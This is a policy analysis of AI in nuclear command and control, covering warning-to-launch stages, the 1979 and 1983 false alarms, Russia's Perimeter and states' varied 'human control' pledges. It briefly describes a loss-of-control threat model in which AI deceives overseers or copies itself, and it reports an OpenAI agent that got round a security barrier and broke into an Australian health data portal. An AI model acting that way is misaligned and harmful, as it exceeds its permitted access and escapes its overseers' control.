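# Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons: what states have agreed about AI, and which risks the agreement leaves out

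## How a decision to use nuclear weapons is made, and where AI could enter it

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and each has a system for detecting an attack, deciding whether to use the weapons and getting the order to the people who fire them. Specialists call this nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Armed forces have automated parts of it since the 1950s, and several are now looking at what modern artificial intelligence could do there. Governments have responded with the principle that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this principle for the United States and China in Lima in November 2024. How much it covers depends on how such a decision is made.

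Much of the diplomacy takes place under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states and bars all other parties from acquiring nuclear weapons. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons but are outside the treaty. The parties meet at a review conference, normally every five years, to assess the treaty and try to agree a final document by consensus. The five recognised powers also hold informal talks with each other, which diplomats call the P5 process.

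### From warning to launch

The American system is the best documented. By some estimates it includes about 250 ground, air and space systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the two demands behind the system's design, that the weapons always work when the President orders their use and that they never work without that order.

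Infrared satellites would probably detect an attack first, from the heat of rising missiles' exhaust, and ground radars would pick the missiles up later in flight. The assessment that reaches the President draws on two independent sources that work by different physics, such as infrared and radar, a practice that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) calls "dual phenomenology". Computers in the SAGE air defence network were already processing radar returns in the 1950s, and by the 1970s warning satellites recognised missile plumes automatically. The newer proposal is to use machine learning to combine data from many more sensors and to distinguish real missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight. Hays reports that the US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered conditions. The Pentagon is also adding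 large constellations of satellites that lack the strict nuclear certification of the older ones, and Hays asks how much weight their data should be given.

If sensors detect a possible launch, officers open a series of conference calls, starting with calls to check the warning data. If the signs of a launch grow stronger, a missile attack conference follows, which connects the President and the defense secretary with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces. AI might help here by making the warning clearer, which would give more people more time to talk. Hays cites some experts who fear that automated aids at this point would make a miscalculation more likely.

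Military leaders then explain the options. A book of prepared war plans reportedly travels with the President in a satchel called the "football", and STRATCOM can draw up an alternative if time allows. Decision-support software, which filters data, assesses threats or ranks options for a person who then decides, has an obvious appeal at this stage. The tools under discussion would model how a crisis might escalate, simulate an adversary's reaction to a given move and identify options the staff had missed. Hays likens them to war games that run almost in real time.

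In the United States, the President alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The President needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, as the Congressional Research Service explains in its brief on launch authority. An officer who doubted that the order was legal would be more likely to try to change it than to refuse it. The National Security Council put the President's authority in writing in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. In India, by contrast, only a political council can authorise use, and a separate executive council advises it. Hays writes that most analysts would give AI no part in this step.

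To give the order, the President proves their identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit". The Pentagon's command centre turns the order into short encrypted messages and sends them by several routes at once, including satellites and aircraft with long trailing antennas. The aircraft's very low frequency signals can reach submerged submarines. AI could find a way around jamming or a cyberattack faster than any operator, but it could also do harm even if it controlled no weapons. Hays gives the example of software that reroutes communications and accidentally cuts out a key decision-maker, which shifts part of the authority to someone else.

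The crews who receive the message check it against sealed codes they already hold, and two people must act together. Most American weapons also have electronic locks, called permissive action links, that prevent arming without the right code. Proposals for this stage would have AI check authentication and spot anomalies. Hays is wary of them because the designers of the locks deliberately slowed the process to leave room for a last human check. Unlike bombers, ballistic missiles cannot turn back after launch.

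A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. If the President wants to fire before the attack damages American weapons or the command system, detection, assessment, consultation, decision and launch must all happen in that time. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service put the President's share of that time at under 10 minutes.

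Nuclear-armed neighbours have less time to assess an attack than states that are far apart. In May 2025 India fired cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistani targets, including an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) argue that this short window gives Pakistan a strong incentive to speed up its response with AI, in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

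Only some decisions have to be made that quickly, however. American submarines would probably survive a first strike, so a President can wait for better information and still retaliate. A President considering using nuclear weapons first, in a war that had not yet turned nuclear, might have days to decide. The pressure to automate comes mainly from the option of launching on warning, before the incoming warheads explode. The United States keeps that option, outside analysts say Russia has it too, and American officials believe China may be moving towards it.

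The nuclear powers classify the details of how they use AI in these steps, so it is hard to establish how much they already use. General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command "will use" AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Ten months later Hays described STRATCOM as exploring such uses, and wrote that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to bring AI into the critical decision points. Su and colleagues found that numerous nuclear-armed states had explored AI for early warning, but did not find it directly associated with the warning networks that China is building and India is seeking to buy. In a September 2026 editorial for Arms Control Today, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Daryl Kimball describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI tools into nuclear command. The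 Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* more cautiously calls integration likely over the next decade.

This is good evidence of experiments and plans, but weak evidence that AI is already used between a warning and a leader's order. AI may also enter through conventional forces. The Pentagon's conventional forces already use it, for instance in Project Maven, which analyses surveillance data, and they share equipment with nuclear forces. The satellites that would carry a nuclear order mostly carry conventional traffic.

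### In, on and out of the loop

Officials usually describe the human role in phrases from the debate over autonomous weapons. A human is "in the loop" when a system cannot act until a person approves the specific action. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes the US Defense Department's 2012 wording, which requires a human operator to select and authorise the targets. A human is "on the loop" when the system can choose and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is "out of the loop" when the system chooses and attacks targets with no human involvement.

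These phrases suit a single weapon better than a chain of command. A President who orders a strike is in the loop for that decision, but may be relying on a warning that software generated while officers watched and on a list of options that software ranked.

### Two false alarms and a Soviet machine

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, and at other US command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off and officers convened a threat assessment conference while staff checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. The officers called off the alert within minutes, and Hays notes that the response never reached the stage of a missile attack conference.

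The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a warning centre outside Moscow when Oko, a new and partly automated satellite system, reported one American intercontinental missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve many more than five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed any of them. Later accounts attribute the error to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

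In both cases people kept a false warning from leading to a nuclear attack, though in different ways. The Americans compared one set of data with another, which a well-designed program could also do. Petrov drew on an idea of what a nuclear war would look like, which was not in the data from Oko. But better software might have recognised the sunlight and spared Petrov the choice, which is what advocates of AI in early warning hope for. Analysts disagree about how close such episodes came to disaster. Some argue that a President who had acted on one of the false warnings within the half-hour would have started a nuclear war. Others reply that a President would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack.

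Soviet planners also worried about a surprise strike that killed the leadership before anyone could order retaliation. To guard against this, they built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. It went on duty in 1985. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how it was supposed to work. In a crisis, the leadership would switch the system on. Sensors would look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system would check whether its links to the high command still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, the power to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio the launch order to the missiles below.

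In Hoffman's account, Perimeter was only partly automatic. Machines checked whether the conditions were met, and people took the last step. Soviet designers considered a version without the officers, but the leadership did not adopt it. Other writers say Perimeter had a fully automatic mode. The commander of Russia's rocket forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service. Russia has not published how it works, and outsiders do not know how much of the present version runs without people.

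Britain dealt with the same fear by having each prime minister write letters to the captains of the missile submarines, with instructions in case they lose all communication with home. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar. The British letters and Perimeter both require a leader to decide something in advance, for a situation the leader may not live to see. Governments were arguing about how much of that decision to leave to a machine some forty years before the meeting in Lima.

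### Loss of control, and what a norm is

A government that let a machine launch nuclear weapons would be delegating the decision, whereas AI researchers use "loss of control" for something nobody has chosen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applies the term to cases where one or more general-purpose AI systems come to "operate outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition because it covers only catastrophic or existential dangers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines the risk more broadly, as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut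 down a model".

Neither definition fits the alarm of 1983. Oko gave a false warning, but Petrov could disregard it and engineers could repair the system. For loss of control in the sense used by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI system would need abilities such as deceiving its overseers or copying itself to other computers, and a tendency to use them against people's intentions. Someone would also have to deploy it where it could do damage. On this point, the report considers how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access and what it is permitted to do. Few settings are as critical as nuclear command, but a system with wide access and permissions elsewhere could escape control without any connection to nuclear weapons.

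A norm is a shared expectation of how states should behave, and it can be strong even if it isn't written into a treaty. The five recognised nuclear powers have not accepted any treaty that bans all use of nuclear weapons, but no state has used one in war since 1945. Many scholars consider this restraint a norm.

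## What the United States and China have agreed since 2024

Biden and Xi affirmed the principle of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. Donald Trump and Xi have since met three times in 2026. Their governments have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other of AI incidents. These agreements are broader than the Lima statement. The most far-reaching one, to keep humans involved in major military operations, has only the US Treasury secretary as its source.

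### The Lima statement

The statement is a single sentence in the White House readout of the meeting. In it, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the sentence before it, the leaders, whose governments had co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions on AI, agree that AI's risks need attention, that AI safety and international cooperation should improve, and that AI should be "for good for all". In the sentence after it, they commit to weighing the risks of military AI carefully and developing the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

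The middle sentence does not mention AI. Taken alone, it would apply just as well to an old-fashioned automatic system like the version of Perimeter that Soviet leaders turned down. The connection to AI comes from its place in the paragraph on AI and from Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who presented it to reporters that day as a statement about AI and nuclear doctrine. It is firmer than the sentences around it, which call only for care and cooperation. But the verb is "maintain", and both governments believed they already had human control, so neither had to change anything to comply.

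Chinese state media report the same commitment. CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a broadcast on whether the two countries had reached a turning point on AI, reports that the two heads of state confirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that they would develop military uses of AI prudently and responsibly. CCTV puts the nuclear and military commitments in one sentence and the White House uses two, but the substance matches, although two sides' accounts of a summit often differ on the most important point. The broadcast dates from October 2026, almost two years after Lima and well into Trump's presidency, which suggests that Beijing still regards the commitment as standing.

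### How the two sides got there

Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI at their summit in Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed the technology's risks and its global governance. CCTV's history mentions no second round while Biden was president.

By the time of the Geneva talks, the United States wanted China to pledge to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made that commitment in a working paper for the 2022 NPT review conference. Twelve days before the talks, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar statement.

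China did not do so that spring, and in September it declined to endorse a document on military AI from a conference in Seoul. According to the White House transcript, a reporter in Lima raised this with Sullivan, described the document as ruling out the use of AI in nuclear launches, and asked whether and how Beijing's position had changed. Sullivan replied that only the Chinese could explain their decision. Asked about it again, he said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

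In November, China accepted a principle that it had previously been unwilling to endorse. Its refusal in Seoul is weak evidence that it had opposed the principle itself, because the document covered many other subjects and came from a conference that China did not run. China may have preferred to make the commitment directly to the United States. Neither government has published anything that settles the question.

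Sullivan presented the Lima statement as the first of its kind between the two countries, but only a starting point: "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there". He did not think that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to an AI system. He described a long-term danger, that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might prove unable to agree on anything in either field. On this view, much of the statement's value was that the two sides had managed to agree on it at all.

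### What kind of commitment it is

The Lima statement is a political affirmation by two leaders, not a treaty. A government that broke it would violate no law, though it would be expected to explain why. Neither leader defined "human control" or said where the decision to use nuclear weapons begins and ends. They set up no inspections or exchange of information about their command systems.

The two leaders also did not assign anyone to follow up on the nuclear commitment. The readout lists several military channels that both wanted to keep open, including defence policy talks and contacts between theatre commanders, but does not connect the commitment with any of them. Sullivan classed it as "nuclear risk reduction", which covers how states try to avoid mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which deals with how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them. Sullivan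 said that responsible nuclear powers had an obligation to work towards further steps, but that whether China would take any was up to China.

The same uncertainty applied to the United States. When asked whether Trump would carry out the agreement, Sullivan said the outgoing administration had received no assurances of any kind.

### The September 2026 dialogue and incident channel

AI returned to the leaders' agenda in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and, according to CCTV, agreed with Xi to hold government talks on it. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first of these talks in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations in New York, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a report of a Commerce Ministry briefing. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the ministry called it the first AI dialogue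 under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism.

This made finance and trade officials responsible for the AI dialogue, and they do not run nuclear forces. They can still pass messages to those who do, and Bessent clearly had influence with Trump. But a dialogue under the trade mechanism is an odd place for a commitment about nuclear command, and neither government has announced that the dialogue will cover one.

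Xi made a state visit to Washington a few days later, from 23 to 25 September. At the White House, he told Trump that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Moneycontrol's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). The visit produced two agreements, and each government published its own version of them.

The White House released the American version, a fact sheet, late on the Friday night. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), published by Axios, it announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet next by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". According to the fact sheet, both sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Xinhua published the Chinese version the next day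 in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). It contains the same two agreements, with the next round of the dialogue "in November", but uses the term "artificial intelligence" throughout.

On 29 September Trump ordered the US government to use the American term in place of "artificial intelligence", on the grounds that "artificial" makes a real technology sound fake. When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the term, the spokesperson replied that China took the US position seriously and respected the US wording, and that the parties could continue to seek consensus, according to Zhao (2026), in *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*. The spokesperson politely avoided adopting the term. The disagreement probably has little practical effect, because the term covers all AI.

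More seriously, neither version of the September agreement defines an incident. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be grave enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. CCTV's broadcast gives an example. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian health data got round a security barrier and broke into the data portal of a government health institute. OpenAI noticed only in August and told the Australians on 10 September. A channel between governments would not have helped before August, because no government knew about the breach. The September texts also leave unclear whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing afterwards, since the system attacked was Australian and the damage was limited.

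Supporters of the channel have compared it to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy work, told CCTV that the company had discussed something similar. The original was an encrypted telegraph link that went into service in August 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly the two governments communicated. They had signed a memorandum setting it up two months earlier. The United States and China have published no equivalent document.

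It is unclear whether the AI channel is working yet. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told CCTV in October that, as far as he understood, it was already running. But Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries were still establishing it. Bessent is the better source because he led the American side of the talks. Both accounts could be true if officials had opened a provisional line in October and were still negotiating its rules.

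In the same speech, to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". That phrase comes close to the wording agreed in Lima, but applies it to AI in general. However, exchanging best practices does not commit either side to a limit, and Trump had said in September that new guardrails might make the United States lose its lead.

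### What the leaders published in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Vladimir Putin joined them for a three-way meeting, the first of its kind, and the three presidents issued a joint declaration.

The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), published in full by Xinhua, does not mention AI. It has four points. The first calls for reform of the United Nations, the second calls for more production of refined fuel, and the third concerns the immunity of state officials and the limits of international courts. In the fourth, the presidents repeat that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The White House released the declaration on the same day, with the United States first in the title.

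A sentence on human control would have belonged in the fourth point. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on that point's opening words in 1985, and the leaders of the five recognised nuclear powers repeated them in January 2022. If the three presidents had added the Lima sentence, Russia would have joined a commitment that until then only the United States and China had made to each other. It is not known why they didn't add it. They may have disagreed, or nobody may have suggested it. They missed an easy chance to restate the principle together, but leaving it out of so short a text is not a retreat from Lima.

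The promised nuclear dialogue could still take it up, but the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda, as Croucher noted in a line-by-line commentary for Newsweek, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026). Putin acknowledged at a news conference that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

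AI did come up when Trump and Xi met separately. In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The longer Chinese original, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), also reports that Trump named "super intelligence", alongside farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. It attributes a different term for the technology to each president, so China had evidently not adopted the American term by November.

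Xi's remark is broader than the Lima statement, since it covers all AI, at all times. But the readout attributes the appeal to Xi alone, whereas both leaders made the affirmation in Lima. According to the readout, the two presidents jointly agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. Neither Chinese account mentions AI in military operations.

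### Bessent's account of a wider agreement

The next day Bessent described an agreement that went well beyond these texts. After returning from Shenzhen, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report of the interview, also quotes him as saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

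No written text of this agreement is publicly known, and neither is a Chinese statement confirming it. More than a week after the agreement, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. Trump's own remarks were less specific. After the summit, he said the two leaders had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. At a White House news conference on 20 November, he spoke of an agreement with Xi to set safety rules for AI together, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). Sputnik's report of that remark does not mention military operations.

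There is still reason to take Bessent's claim seriously. The secretary had led the AI talks with He Lifeng and gone to Shenzhen for the summit, and the claim fits what Xi had been saying in public since September. But Bessent was also listing the achievements of a trip that Reuters judged to have produced few tangible victories, and an official in that position might well describe a sympathetic exchange between two presidents as an agreement. Trump and Xi probably discussed the subject without either objecting to the principle. It is much less clear whether China considers itself committed to anything.

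The three formulations also differ in scope. The first covers any military decision that AI makes, which would include much routine work such as air defence and electronic warfare. If the presidents agreed to that version, they have accepted a limit on large parts of modern warfare. The other two cover only "major" actions or operations, and Bessent did not say what makes an action major, so under either of them each government can decide for itself where the limit lies.

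If China did confirm the narrower version, that version would add three things to the Lima agreement. It would mention AI explicitly, and it would apply to conventional war, where both armed forces are much closer to using autonomous systems than they are in nuclear command. Because a nuclear strike is a major military action by any definition, it would also put Trump's authority behind a principle that the public record otherwise ties to Biden.

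The November 2026 wording could be weaker than Lima's in one respect, because Lima requires human *control* over a decision, while Bessent spoke of humans being *involved* in one. A case in the CCTV broadcast, first reported by CNN in September, shows how weak a safeguard involvement can be. An American patrol at sea was preparing to board a merchant ship because of an intelligence report that the ship was carrying nuclear material. Just before the operation, an officer reread the report and found that AI had helped produce it. An analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. People had been involved at every stage, so Bessent's rule would not have prevented the boarding if the officer had not reread the report. If the two governments came to treat the November 2026 wording as the successor to Lima, they would have extended the principle to more weapons but required less of the people in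 charge of them.

Bessent insisted that the agreement would hold whatever happened in the race for AI supremacy. On the Monday of that week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

There has been no public sign of the dialogue since September. Both governments had scheduled a round for November, and Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, but by early December neither government had announced that the round had taken place. Bessent and He may have covered the subject in Shenzhen without calling it a session of the dialogue, or the round may have been postponed. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

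## What "human control" means in the different texts

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, or at least of the decision to use them. The Arms Control Association calls this "a broad but loose consensus". It is loose partly because governments worded their commitments differently. Some wordings cover most of the steps from the first warning to the launch, while others cover only a leader's approval of the launch.

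### The wordings side by side

The oldest and most detailed joint text is *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States for that year's NPT review conference. In it, the three states commit to human control of every action critical to informing or executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, a provision of the annual defence act that the U.S. Congress passed in December 2024, deals mainly with how the armed forces carry out the President's order. Russia included a line on human involvement in its national report to the 2026 review conference. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter commentary on that report by Strategic Simplicity, describes the line as apparently new for Russia.

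The first four texts below concern a single stage of the chain of command, and the next two concern several. The last three describe an aim in general terms.

| Who and when | Key words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, Lima, 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| India, 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions, perhaps not only the one to use |
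| Pakistan, 2025 | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision |
| U.S. Congress, 2024 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution |
| United States, national report, 2026 | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Information and advice, execution |
| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Every critical action in information, advice and execution |
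| United Kingdom, 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Authority over the weapons |
| China, 2025 | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" | Responsibility, and control of "all relevant weapons systems" |
| Russia, 2026 | "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" | The whole field, with no stage specified |

Two sources quote India's statement differently. The table uses the Arms Control Association's quotation from Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri's February 2026 speech at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, quotes him as saying in the same speech that "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". The table's version is broader because decisions about nuclear weapons could include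 targets and alert levels. Ballawar's version is narrower but stricter, because it rules out a machine deciding under human supervision.

Pakistan supported a principle that it attributed to "some states" and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it, but did not make a pledge about its own weapons. However, it had already endorsed the document from the 2024 Seoul conference on military AI, which repeats the wording of the three-power paper. Pakistan's broadest commitment therefore covers as much as Britain's or France's.

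Section 1638 opens with a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force, that AI offers opportunities in early warning networks, strategic communications and planning. It then states a policy that AI "should not compromise" the integrity of nuclear safeguards, whether through the functioning of the weapons, the checks that an order is genuine, or the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out the President's decision. A positive action here is something a person must do before the order can go ahead, so an officer who merely fails to stop a machine has not taken one.

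Congress did not specify which steps need such an action, and "should not compromise" is weaker than a ban. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, interprets it as allowing AI in early warning and communications while people keep final authorisation. That fits the text, although Congress assumed that the President would decide and protected human action in the steps that follow.

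The executive branch has gone further than the law. The Biden administration's nuclear posture review of October 2022 promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The Trump administration's 2026 report keeps the human in the loop "in all cases" but omits the phrase "all actions critical to". The new wording, read literally, could be stricter, because every part of informing the President would need a human, or looser, because one human somewhere in the process would be enough. The change may also be only editorial. Both versions cover the decision to stop using nuclear weapons, which none of the other texts mentions.

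The word "informing" matters more as AI spreads through the American command. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, reports that STRATCOM's commander said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission and help it interpret vast streams of data. This goes further than the previous commander's statement a year earlier that the command "will use" AI, but it does not show that AI already shapes nuclear warnings, since STRATCOM analyses much else.

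Britain's own wording comes from its defence AI strategy of June 2022, which promises political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". Ministers thus openly allowed for AI in nuclear systems. The word "political" means that politicians, rather than generals or machines, have the final say, but it has little bearing on the data that reach the prime minister. France has no separate formula, and its national report for the 2026 conference refers back to the three-power paper.

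China's wording, from a November 2025 white paper on arms control, is based on responsibility. This is a weaker idea than control, because a leader can be responsible for what a machine does without having been able to stop it. The second half of the sentence is stronger, because it puts "all relevant weapons systems" under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. However, it does not mention nuclear weapons or make clear which systems are "relevant". The submission on military AI to the United Nations by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) is equally general and calls for the technology to stay "secure, reliable, and controllable". The Lima statement is still the clearest thing China has said about human control over nuclear weapons.

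Russia's report applies human control to the whole field of nuclear weapons, adds strict control by the highest military and political leaders, and calls this approach "an absolute constant". It also notes that under Russian doctrine the president decides whether to use the weapons. The head of Russia's missile forces, Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, had been more conditional in a newspaper interview in December 2024. According to Su and colleagues, he called it "currently impractical" to replace a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons, because the technology was not yet fully understood. That reason would no longer apply if the technology improved.

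Israel and North Korea have taken no clear public position. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could not easily publish a rule about who decides to use them. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces gives Kim Jong Un command over them, but also provides for an automatic and immediate strike, under a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether a person or a machine would launch that strike.

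### Why Russia rejects "meaningful human control"

In its national report, Russia promises human "involvement" and "judgment", but its diplomats object when other governments put those words into texts on military AI. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, Russia accepted human control over AI-enabled weapons as "an important constraint" but called it inappropriate to introduce "meaningful human control", "forms and degree of human involvement" or "context-appropriate human control and judgement". It had used almost the same language about control in a 2024 submission on autonomous weapons, so its position was not a reaction to one UN debate.

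Russia's first argument is that these terms have no general relation to law and only politicise the discussion. In a June working paper, the Russian Federation (2026) extended the argument to "responsible" military AI, the term that Western governments prefer, and asked who would decide whether a state's use was responsible, and by what criteria. Russian diplomats suspect that a group of leading countries would decide, and would write rules to suit themselves and hold back the technology elsewhere. They also argue that it is premature to discuss restrictions until governments agree on what "AI" means.

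There is something in this. No treaty defines "meaningful", and other nuclear powers are wary of a fixed standard too. Su and colleagues report that Britain wants the degree of human involvement to vary with the weapon and the circumstances, while the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment". "Appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful". (The United States applies its stricter "in the loop" standard only to nuclear weapons.)

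But Russia applies this objection inconsistently. It accepts the term "human control", which has no agreed definition either. Its 2026 paper dismisses "reliability, explainability and traceability" as subjective categories, but lists greater reliability among the ways to maintain human control. If governments must agree on terms before they can discuss restrictions, and Russia rejects most of the terms they propose, that discussion cannot begin.

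The more practical reason is probably what Russia counts as control. Both papers let each state choose its forms of control and allow control by means "other than direct control". Their examples include testing, training, and limits on the types of targets, the area and the length of an operation. All of these could be in place without anyone watching the weapon. The 2025 submission also requires that a human operator "or the upper-level control system" be able to change what the weapon is doing or switch it off, and the upper-level system could be another machine. Someone who insisted on "meaningful" control would ask whether these arrangements were enough.

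These lists cover AI-enabled weapons in general. Russia may hold nuclear weapons to a higher standard, as the wording "decisive" involvement suggests, but it has not published one.

### Five hard cases

Leaders are unlikely to hand the whole nuclear decision to a machine, and the wordings are harder to apply when software takes over some parts of the chain and people keep the rest. In the comparison below, "silent" means that a wording does not cover the case. India's and Pakistan's wordings mostly give the same results as Lima's.

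| Case | Lima: the decision to use | U.S. Congress: positive actions in execution | Three powers: informing and executing | UK: political control | China: ultimate responsibility | Russia: decisive involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI classifies a radar track as a missile | Silent | Silent | Satisfied only if people can check it | Satisfied | Silent | Satisfied |
| AI ranks the strike options | Silent | Silent | Satisfied only if staff can change the list | Satisfied | Silent | Satisfied |
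| AI retargets missiles after the order, and nobody approves the change | Unclear | Breached | Breached | Breached | Breached | Unclear |
| A leader arms a system that later launches by itself | Unclear | Breached | Breached | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| A leader has four minutes and one recommendation | Satisfied | Silent | Satisfied, but at odds with a separate clause on time | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

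The Lima statement does not cover software that labels a radar track as an incoming warhead, when that label goes into the warning the President hears. Congress listed early warning among the promising uses of AI. Russia's 2025 submission even recommends reducing risk by giving priority to AI that gathers and processes information for commanders.

Only the three-power paper sets a limit here, because it covers actions that inform a nuclear decision, and few do more to inform one than identifying a missile. The paper probably requires that officers be able to check an automated label against other evidence, such as a second type of sensor, and reject it. It can't require a person to classify every track, because warning satellites were recognising missile plumes automatically long before 2022, and the three governments described their commitment as "consistent with long-standing policy". Sending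 the label straight to the leader would breach the commitment. An officer who saw only the label and passed it on would be involved but hardly in control, and the paper requires both.

The same reasoning applies to a ranked list of strike options, but the ranking is harder to check. A second sensor can show whether a track is a missile, but no comparable test can show whether the second option should have been ranked first. To satisfy the three-power wording, staff would need enough time and knowledge to reorder the list and to add an option that the software had left out. Kimball warns that the speed of AI may endanger human oversight of both nuclear plans and the decisions based on them.

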